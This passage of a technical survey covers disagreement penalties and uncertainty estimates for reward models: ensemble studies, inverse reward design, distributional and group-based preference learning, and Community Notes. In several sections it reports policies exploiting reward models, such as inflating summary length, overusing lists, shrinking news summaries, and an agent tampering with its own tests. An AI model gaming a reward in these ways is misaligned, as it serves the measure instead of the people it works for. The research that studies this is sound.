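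Reward models that output their own mean and standard deviation have a subtler version of the problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that multiplying all of a model's means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale. Suppose one answer has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, and another has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. With λ = 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0.5, so the first answer wins. Doubling the means and standard deviations changes the rewards to −2 and 0, so the second wins. The winner changes even though λ is the same and both models fit the training data equally well.

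The paper's remedy is to collect two more labels for individual answers, one for whether the answer clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and an answer clears them with probabilities of 84% and 50%. Under a normal distribution, its mean is 1 and 0 lies one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is also 1. The distance between the bars is then the unit for λ. In the paper's experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the unit depended on those models.

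Even when reward models use the same units, differences in their zero points can change which answer ranks higher under a disagreement penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose two reward models both give answer X a 3, but give answer Y a 2 and a 4. The mean scores are equal, so any disagreement penalty ranks X higher. If the first model scored every answer to this prompt 2 points higher, X would get 5 and 3, Y would get 4 and 4, and the penalty would rank Y higher. Ranking by the lowest score would also switch from X to Y. The mean scores would stay equal, since the shift raises both by 1.

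Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores by one overall constant, which leaves in place any offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a small term to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. This pulls the scores for each prompt towards a common centre. Models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, don't need the correction.

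Park and colleagues' list shows that the rankings of any cautious rule meeting their other requirements depend on the shared zero point or the shared unit. If rankings must stay the same when the shared unit changes, rather than when the shared zero point changes, the designer must replace the soft minimum with a rule from a family based on powers and products of the scores. Those rules need a meaningful zero and usually positive scores. The mean is the only rule that belongs to both families, and it ignores disagreement.

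### Estimating the spread from a few scorers

Five scorers give a poor estimate of how widely a larger group would disagree. For normally distributed scores from n scorers, the standard error of the estimated variance is √(2/(n − 1)) as a fraction of the true variance. With five scorers, this is about 71%. If the true variance is 1, the estimate will fall between about 0.12 and 2.8 in 95% of cases. Reducing the error to 10% would take 201 scorers.

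This formula uses the variance that divides by n − 1, which statisticians prefer for samples, while Coste and colleagues divide by n. For option B, dividing by n − 1 gives a variance of 20 and a break-even λ of 0.1, while dividing by n gives 16 and 0.125. A designer who copies a value of λ should check which version of the variance it was used with.

The errors also matter more under optimisation. Among thousands of candidate answers, some will have five scores that are close together by chance, even though a larger group would be divided. Searching for the highest m − λv tends to select these answers, just as searching for the highest mean tends to select answers whose mean is overestimated.

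Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because five scores aren't enough to estimate the finer features of a distribution, such as its skew. But the soft minimum doesn't require estimating those features separately. Its problems are that it reacts strongly to a single low score when β is small, and that a small sample tends to make it too high. For example, if 5% of people would strongly object to an answer, a panel of five has a 77% chance of including none of them. If everyone else agrees about the answer, every rule in the family returns the mean for such a panel.

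The worst-case rule also becomes stricter as the number of scorers grows. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the lowest of five scores is about −1.16 on average, and the lowest of 100 is about −2.51.

Sampling error arises only when the scorers are a sample from a larger group. For example, an ensemble of five reward models is a sample of the many models that the same training could have produced. If a designer wants to combine five particular moral theories, those five are the whole group, so the variance across them is exact.

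A larger panel doesn't help if the low scores come from an unreliable scorer. In one test, Montero and colleagues corrupted each label for one criterion with a probability of one half. The worst-case rule then gave that criterion about 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while their soft minimum gave it 1.2 times.

### Transforming each score before adding

Because the logarithm doesn't affect rankings, the soft minimum ranks answers the same way as the average of −exp(−s_i/β). This average puts each score through a concave curve, which flattens as scores rise. Raising a low score therefore counts for more than raising a high score by the same amount, so a spread-out set of scores does worse than an even set with the same mean. If the curve always rises, the result can't go against a unanimous preference, and a scorer who rates two answers equally can't affect the choice between them.

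*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas) compares several curves applied to scores, each of which may come from a moral system or a person. The table shows three of these curves applied to options A and B, first with the original scores and then after subtracting 5 from every score, as if doing nothing had been worth 5.

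| Curve | A | B | A, after shift | B, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: 1 − exp(−s) | 0.998 | 0.800 | 0.63 | −28.7 |
| Split: log(1 + s) above zero, 1 − exp(−s) below | 1.95 | 1.92 | 0.69 | −28.0 |
| Linear plus exponential: 1 + s − exp(−s) | 7.00 | 8.80 | 1.63 | −25.7 |

The exponential curve gives the same ranking as the soft minimum with β = 1, so shifting all the scores can't change which option wins. The third curve switches from B to A after the shift, because the dissenter's 0 becomes a loss of 5. Smith and colleagues want the result to depend on where zero is, because they treat zero as the value of taking no action and think losses should weigh more than gains. But somebody then has to decide what counts as a loss for each scorer.

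For small disagreements, every smooth curve acts like a variance penalty with

λ = −f″(m) / (2f′(m))

where f′ is the slope of the curve and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The exponential curve 1 − exp(−s/β) has the same λ everywhere, 1/(2β). For log(1 + s), λ is 1/(2(1 + m)), which falls from 0.25 at a mean of 1 to 0.05 at a mean of 9. A designer who thinks that disagreement matters more when an answer is mediocre than when nearly everyone is delighted could use a curve like this one.

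Concave curves are still sensitive to units. In one small grid world, multiplying the performance scores by 100 lowered the exponential agent's average result during training from 3.2 to −27.9. The average for the agent using the split curve, which keeps rising noticeably at high scores, rose from 4.3 to 4.9.

Smith and colleagues chose soft rules partly because the strict worst-case rule can keep the system from acting at all. If 20 scorers each have an independent 10% chance of rating an action below zero, there is an 88% chance that at least one will, and the worst-case rule then ranks doing nothing above that action. A soft rule can allow an action that causes a small loss for one scorer and large gains for the rest. If the soft rule still rejects an action that the plain sum would have chosen, and no other usable plan remains, Smith and colleagues suggest that the system ask a human.

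Smith and colleagues also apply the curve at a different point in the calculation, to each scorer's expected total reward. Language-model training typically computes the penalty for each answer and then averages over answers, so it penalises the earlier coin toss between 10 and 0. Under Smith and colleagues' rule, the toss counts the same as a sure 5 for each person, because both expect 5 from it. This satisfies the assumption about shared indifference in Harsanyi's theorem, but the theorem implies that a curved rule must then break another assumption, that society's own choices between gambles follow expected utility.

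## Does the penalty help when all scorers estimate the same goal?

When all the scorers estimate the same goal, a disagreement penalty is a precaution against factual error, so experiments can test whether it works. Researchers have tried it on simulated robots and language models, and mostly found that several scorers do better than one. Their results differ on how much the penalty improves on plain averaging.

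### Many goals behind one written reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a single reward that a designer wrote by hand as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as the definition of it.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She has only grass and dirt in mind, and writes a reward that works well on that terrain. Later the robot meets lava. Alice's reward doesn't penalise crossing lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally will drive into it.

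A reward with a heavy charge for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's lava-free maps. The robot therefore has no reason to think that Alice meant the reward she wrote and not the lava-avoiding one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a probability:

P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(c · V)

Here V is the value, under the true goal, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The constant c reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true goal. The robot samples several goals from this distribution and uses them as the scorers.

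Suppose a square of lava is worth −10, 0 and 10 under three sampled goals. A short path crosses one such square and is otherwise worth 5, while a detour is worth 3. The short path is worth 5 on average, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava despite its uncertainty. The short path is worth −5 under the worst-case rule, so a robot using that rule takes the detour. The variance penalty gives the same result for any λ above 0.03. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the worst-case rule, but a follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward has low variance.

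They tested the method in small grid worlds with no lava in the training maps and about 5% lava in the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. In another version, lava gave the same reading as the target on one of the robot's two sensors and the same reading as grass on the other. The cautious robot headed for the location that registered as the target on both sensors.

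A harder version had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method still worked when Alice's reward used these measurements directly. Every method did much worse when her reward relied on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target. If the classifier labels lava as a target, all the sampled goals use the same wrong label, so their scores for lava differ little.

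### The first ensembles for language models

In 2023 Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the variance penalty and the worst-case rule on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Their reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Following Gao and colleagues' design, they scored the results with a gold reward model, which had 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they also optimised against each of the five reward models alone.

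In best-of-K selection with a quarter of the labels flipped, the gold score eventually fell under the plain mean but not under the variance penalty or the worst-case rule. With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules ended about 75% above the average result for a single reward model when labels were flipped, and about 30% above it when none were. But a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so percentage gains in its score are hard to interpret. In prompt-by-prompt comparisons, the ensembles beat the single models only about 58% of the time.

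The table gives these win rates against single reward models, with a quarter of the labels flipped and λ = 0.5.

| Optimisation | Size of each reward model | Plain mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best of 12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best of 12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
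| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-K, most of the gain came from averaging. In reinforcement learning, the penalty added 7 or 8 percentage points, and with the smallest reward models, averaging without the penalty was hardly better than using a single model.

The variance across the ensemble suggests why. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the plain mean with noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold, so the policy moved towards answers on which the reward models disagreed. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%.

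The penalty alone reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score, and the result held when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required β = 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Four or five reward models worked better than three, and most reasonable values of λ worked well.

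The sample answers show errors that a gold score can fail to reflect. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided most of the repetition, but placed Seattle–Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 13 miles south.

### Varying the pretraining

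Coste and colleagues' five reward models all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times. This gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article.

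On familiar data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones agreed with human choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when one of them was used to select answers. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Part of the overestimate therefore came from the shared pretraining, and an ensemble whose models differ only in fine-tuning can't detect that part.

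The next table compares ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter models. It shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer above the starting model's.

| Scorers | Rule | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | – | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
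| Five pretraining seeds | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds | Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Varying the pretraining helped on both tasks, but penalising disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation did not help on either. For helpful replies, the penalty lowered performance by more than the varied pretraining had raised it. In reinforcement learning, the plain mean did better in some settings and the penalty did better in others.

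Coste and colleagues may have found a different result because their reward models were mostly much smaller and they had deliberately corrupted a quarter of the labels. The penalty may be most useful when individual scorers are unreliable. Eisenstein and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With their smallest reward models, the penalty did slightly better than the mean on Reddit summaries, by 73.1% to 72.1%.

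### Exploits that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways in which the trained policies had drifted from the human-approved examples. They identified five that even the ensemble with varied pretraining failed to prevent:

- In helpful replies, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
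- The longest stretch of text that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- Those news summaries also became less specific, and fewer of them included numbers.

Some of these habits exaggerate a slight human preference. For example, annotators favoured somewhat longer Reddit summaries, but not nearly as long as the policy's. A very short news summary is also an easy way to avoid factual errors.

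The five results come from ensembles that used the plain mean, so they don't directly test a disagreement penalty. A penalty might have reduced the use of lists, since only three of the five reward models produced the 50% rate when used alone. But it could do little about a behavior that all five reward about equally.

### Cheaper ensembles

Ensembles often need more computing resources to train or run than a single reward model, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, reduced this need with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Their five reward models shared one base model and differed only in these matrices. Models built this way tend to be too alike, so the researchers added a term to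 the training objective that favours differences between the matrices.

On Reddit summaries, a policy trained on the mean of this ensemble still overoptimised. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean prevented the fall in gold score across four random seeds. Both cases used the same ensemble, so the experiment isolates the effect of the penalty and supports it more clearly than Eisenstein and colleagues' results do. However, the gold model that judged the summaries also supplied the training labels.

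Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three output layers on one shared network and used the lowest of the three scores. The policy reached about the same gold score as one trained with three full reward models, and the shared network needed less memory and training time. But all three scores depend on the same internal description of the answer, so a flaw in that description affects all of them.

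### Uncertainty from a single model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did without an ensemble. A reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer turns the embedding into a score. Zhang and colleagues estimate how unreliable the score is from how unfamiliar the embedding e is:

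uncertainty = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

The matrix M summarises the embeddings in the training data, and b sets the overall width of the estimate. Suppose all embeddings have length one, and the training data contain 100 answers whose embeddings point in one direction and one whose embedding is at right angles to them. Ignoring a small correction term in M, a new answer of the common type has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one of the rare type has an uncertainty of b. The estimate measures how far an answer is from the training data, so it can flag an unfamiliar answer even if every member of an ensemble gives it the same score.

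Zhang and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the final answers. On Reddit summaries, subtracting this uncertainty from the reward won 50% of comparisons against ordinary training and lost 30%. It also beat a disagreement penalty based on three smaller reward models, by 64% to 26%. The margins were smaller on conversations, where it beat ordinary training by 33.5% to 27%.

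They argue that penalising each answer separately is too pessimistic, because it assumes a different worst case for every answer. Their method, AdvPO, finds the plausible setting of the last layer that makes the policy's average reward as low as possible relative to a set of reference answers, and trains the policy against that setting. AdvPO beat the separate penalties by 67% to 30% on Reddit summaries. Much of the lead may come from the reference answers, since AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%.

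Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found the opposite in their grid worlds, where choosing a separate worst case for every step kept the robot out of lava more reliably than choosing one for the whole path. They suspected this was because they had sampled a limited number of goals. A single worst case works only if one sampled goal is pessimistic about every type of terrain at once.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimated uncertainty from the reward model's weights. They used a Laplace approximation, which measures how quickly the fit to the training data worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. An answer's score is uncertain if many nearby settings of the weights fit almost as well but score the answer differently. They tested a 70-million-parameter reward model in best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 candidates.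 Without a penalty, the gold score fell at large K. Penalties based on this uncertainty gave considerably better results, with little difference between subtracting the variance and subtracting the standard deviation.

### Letting uncertainty limit the policy's movement

A newer approach leaves the reward unchanged and uses the variance to control how far the policy moves. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) multiplies the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of that answer's reward. The penalty for making an answer twice as likely is then four times as large if the variance is 4 instead of 1.

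They prove a guarantee for a closely related method, in which the variance multiplies the squared change in each answer's probability. The variance-aware policy is at least as likely to improve on the starting model as a policy trained under an ordinary limit on movement. The proof assumes that each reward equals the true reward plus a normally distributed error, with errors that average zero and are independent across answers. It also assumes that the variances are known and that the variance-aware limit is at least as tight as the ordinary one. The exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found violate the assumptions about errors. If a reward model overrates lists in general, its errors on lists don't average zero and aren't independent.

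Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with the variance-aware method and 80 with ordinary PPO for each combination of policy model and reward source. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, 29% of the PPO policies did worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. In six other combinations, using Mistral-7B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the share was between 5 and 29 percentage points lower with the variance-aware method. The method made training more predictable, but it did not significantly change the average reward in any of the seven combinations.

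Those six combinations are weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result. A language model gave each text a range of scores between 1 and 100 for its aesthetic value. Training used random scores from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward, so the errors averaged zero by construction. There was also little to gain or lose, because the standard deviation between ordinary policies was at most about 0.4 points on the 100-point scale.

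*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses uncertainty to give unreliable rewards less weight in GRPO, a training algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The paper reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, also target the biases themselves by building the reward from a small number of non-negative components. This is meant to keep features such as length and style from dominating the score, and they report substantially less overoptimisation.

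### Who judged the results

Most of these studies measured success with another reward model.

| Study | Largest policy | What judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters | A 7-billion-parameter reward model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | PaLM-2-XXS | A larger reward model, and PaLM 2 |
| Zhai and colleagues | 7 billion | Reward models with 6 billion and 3 billion parameters |
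| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | GPT-4 with human labelling, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model |
| Yang and colleagues | 1.4 billion | A 7-billion-parameter reward model |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 1.3 billion | A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 7 billion | A larger reward model, or the midpoint of a score range |

A judge that resembles the scorers may share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues checked for this by also using PaLM 2 as a judge, a language model that had not seen the reward models' training data. This exposed more reward hacking than judging with their larger reward model, which was trained on the same data as the ensemble. Studies without such a check may therefore overstate how well the penalty works. The human-assisted comparisons by Zhang and colleagues are the best evidence that caution can improve answers in practice, but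 they support using a single model's uncertainty rather than disagreement within an ensemble.

The policies are also tiny by current standards. Zhang and colleagues named models of about 70 billion parameters as a next step, but even those would be well behind today's leading systems. The policies also wrote only summaries and chat replies, and an agent that can tamper with its own tests has many more ways to exploit a reward.

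### What caution costs

Scorers also disagree about good answers that are unfamiliar. Suppose three reward models score an unusual but correct solution at 9, and two that were trained on nothing like it score it at 4. The mean score is 7 and the variance is 6, so with λ = 0.5 the solution's reward is 4. A routine answer that all five models score at 5 would earn a higher reward. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a cautious robot in Alice's world would avoid an unexpected giant pot of gold as well as lava.

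Zhai and colleagues saw signs of this in training. The penalty raised the gold score but lowered the ensemble's own score, possibly because it discouraged unfamiliar answers whether they were good or bad. They warn that it may be too conservative about high-quality answers only slightly outside the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deliberately penalises unusual answers in best-of-K selection, on the grounds that a reward model is accurate mainly for answers typical of the policy. That makes sense for routine requests, but it is a poor fit when a user wants a new idea, because that requires an unusual answer.

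A strong KL penalty reduced performance more than a disagreement penalty in Coste and colleagues' experiments. It discourages unfamiliar answers even when all the scorers rate them highly, whereas a disagreement penalty allows those answers.

When scorers disagree because data is missing, developers can also ask people about the disputed answers instead of only avoiding them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected these questions to be essential, since Alice could tell the robot to avoid lava and still collect the gold. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training began, and left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep retraining the reward models on new human judgements.

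## Does the penalty help when the scorers hold different values?

When all the scorers estimate one goal, researchers can check the results against a gold score. People who want different things share no gold score, so experiments need another measure of success, such as how the worst-off group fares or whether opposed groups both approve. Few such experiments exist, and most replace the people with two sets of labelling instructions, simulated users, or the criteria in a marking scheme, which are easier to study. The main exception is Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X that has combined the ratings of real, often opposed people since 2021.

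### Learning a spread from anonymous comparisons

A disagreement penalty needs a spread of scores for each answer, but many preference datasets contain only comparisons and don't record who made them. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning for this situation. Their reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the simpler of two versions, answer a has a mean μ_a and a standard deviation σ_a, and the model predicts

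P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If a's mean is one point higher than b's and both standard deviations are 0.5, a should win 92% of comparisons. If one of the standard deviations is 3, a should win only 63%.

A single split vote could mean that two answers are about equally good or that opinions about one of them vary widely. Over many comparisons the two cases look different, because an answer that divides people sometimes beats answers with much higher mean scores and sometimes loses to answers with much lower ones. The second, categorical version of the method gives each answer a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have two peaks.

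Unlike an ensemble's spread, this spread should not vanish as the data grow. But it captures only disagreement that affects which answer people choose. Suppose half the annotators would score two answers 10 and 8, and the other half would score them 2 and 0. Scores for each answer vary a lot, yet everyone prefers the first. The formula treats the two scores as independent draws, as if different people had judged the two answers, so with these scores the first answer would win only 75% of the time. To match the unanimous votes, the model has to learn much smaller spreads than the real ones.

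Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset that mixes two kinds of judgement. In half the comparisons, annotators picked the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The reward models received no label showing which kind of judgement each comparison reflected. The researchers measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about which answer was more helpful. For a cautious score, they used the 0.01-quantile, the value that only 1% of an answer's score distribution falls below.

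| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ordinary score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, 0.01-quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ordinary score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
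| Categorical, 0.01-quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious model preferred harmful answers about half as often as the standard model did, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. All of the protection came from using the quantile, since both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did when judged by their ordinary scores.

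The models could also be used to detect that the data were mixed. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution. For the mean-and-spread model, this share was 89% on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the combined data.

The 0.01-quantile of a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ, so using it is the same as applying a standard deviation penalty with γ = 2.33. This penalty can reverse a ranking only if the answer with the higher mean also has the wider spread. It helped here because the harmful answers tended to be the divisive ones, and because the test counted the objectors as right. In the Pell Grant example, the same rule would hurt the minority. The grant information has a 20% win rate, so any normal model that reproduces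 that rate must give it the lower mean, and the quantile would lower its score further because opinions about it vary so much.

In this experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues only ranked fixed pairs of answers. They did not train a policy against the quantile score, so they did not test whether an optimiser would find harmful answers whose low quantile the model overestimates.

### Giving the spread a scale

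*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proved that comparisons alone don't fix the scale of such a spread. The ranking under m − λv can therefore change with the scale. Ranking by a quantile avoids this problem, because doubling every mean and standard deviation doubles every quantile and leaves the ranking unchanged. The scale still matters in training, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient β.

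With the paper's remedy, labels for whether an answer clears a low bar and a high bar, both numbers follow directly. Let z_low and z_high be the points at which Φ equals the probabilities of clearing the two bars. Then

standard deviation = (high bar − low bar) / (z_low − z_high)

mean = low bar + standard deviation × z_low

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. An answer with a 98% chance of clearing the lower bar and a 2% chance of clearing the higher one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 2.

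In the experiments, both labels for an answer came from a single score, so the labels contain no disagreement between people. The model still has to learn that disagreement from split votes. The paper reports that its model did better than other reward models on four datasets with divided preferences, both in predicting votes and when a policy was optimised against its scores.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, use disagreement earlier, while training an ordinary reward model. They had a language model judge each training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to score the two responses far apart when the judgements agreed and closer together when they split. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates of how ten people would vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on 106 test pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, but hardly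 changed on pairs with one correct answer. The researchers did not train a policy, and ten samples from one language model may not differ the way ten people do.

### Separating people into groups

A distribution of anonymous scores can show that people disagree, but not what a particular person wants. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues infer a short numerical description of a person's preferences from several comparisons that person made. The reward model takes this description as an extra input, and the policy can too. Their reward models predicted preferences 10 to 25% better than earlier methods on language tasks.

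They ran into the problem of units, because the scores inferred for different users had very different scales. This disrupted training and made it hard to identify where users disagreed. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer the answer to the alternatives. These probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, so a designer could use them to calculate a variance across users. But they amount to a separate Borda count for each person and understate strong preferences.

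*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a single shared policy to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. It first proves that training on one pooled reward must leave a gap between what a group gets and the best it could get. The lower bound on this gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

Their method has two stages. The first sorts users into groups. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each user to the model that best predicts that user's choices, refits each model to its own users, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The second stage trains the policy. Each step finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise it. Because this worst-case rule applies to a group's average over many answers, the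 policy can still give an answer that one group dislikes if it serves that group well enough on others. A worst-case rule applied to every answer would discourage this.

In a small experiment, GPT-2 learned to continue film reviews. One group, which accounted for 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the other wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two wishes were compatible, so one policy could satisfy both groups.

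A larger experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to simulate the users. When one group of users outnumbered the other by ten to one, an ordinary reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often trained policies beat the starting model according to GPT-4, for three pairs of groups. In each cell, the first figure is for the group that was the majority in the 10:1 data, and the second is for the other group.

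| Pair of groups | Ordinary training, 1:1 data | Ordinary training, 10:1 data | Max-min training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% | 57.5%, 60.0% |
| Second pair | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% |
| Third pair | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

Max-min training helped the second group without hurting the first. Its reward models learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary training on 1:1 data. There, the second group gained about 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. The test had only 50 prompts, so a single prompt could change the score by about two points, and the smaller gains could be due to chance.

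The arbitrary zero points of reward models are a problem here too. If one group's reward model scored every answer 5 points lower, that group would look worst off even when the policy served it well. Max-min training might then optimise only for that group.

### Penalising disagreement between criteria

Montero and colleagues' Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO) offers better evidence about what caution does during training. It applies a soft minimum to several reward signals, but these are criteria for a good answer, not the views of different people.

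Montero and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question had 5 to 17 criteria, and a language model judged whether an answer met each one. RVPO generates 16 answers to a question and standardises the scores on each criterion across them, so each score shows how an answer compares with the other 15.

Suppose 15 of the 16 answers meet an easy criterion, and the one that fails it is the only one to meet a hard criterion. That answer's standardised scores are 3.87 on the hard criterion and −3.87 on the easy one, while each of the others gets −0.26 and 0.26. Both pairs average zero, so a plain mean treats all the answers as equally good. With β = 0.5, the setting that RVPO reached by the end of medical training, the soft minimum is about −3.5 for the first answer and −0.06 for each of the others. The soft minimum therefore heavily penalises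 an answer for failing a criterion that nearly every other answer meets, and excelling on another criterion does little to make up for it.

The researchers evaluated the models on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health questions with its own marking criteria. They ran each method five times and tested six checkpoints per run. These are the average results for the largest model:

| How the reward combined the criteria | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
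|---|---|---|
| Mean of the standardised criteria | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Lowest criterion | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |

RVPO's best checkpoint scored 0.254, compared with 0.207 for the plain mean. The difference was much larger at the end of training, when the model trained on the plain mean had lost most of its earlier performance. This fits the idea that a penalty delays overoptimisation, but the rankings varied with model size. The explicit variance penalty did about as well as the soft minimum at 7 billion parameters, but at 3 billion it finished at 0.023, below the plain mean's 0.111.

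Choosing better weights may give much of the same benefit. In a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters, Montero and colleagues kept the mean but gave the more important criteria more weight after standardising. The final score rose from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above the 0.204 from an RVPO run. They chose RVPO's settings using the medical results at this size rather than a separate set of questions, though the same settings worked at the other two sizes.

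An answer can be both accurate and complete, so a low score on either usually means the model could improve. When people hold opposed values, there may be no answer that satisfies everyone. Raising the lowest score would then move the answer towards one person's view and away from another's, and RVPO's results don't show whether that makes the policy better.

### Rewarding agreement between opposing camps

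Community Notes looks for approval from people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the algorithm, as Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, is a matrix factorisation, which predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

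rating = c + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

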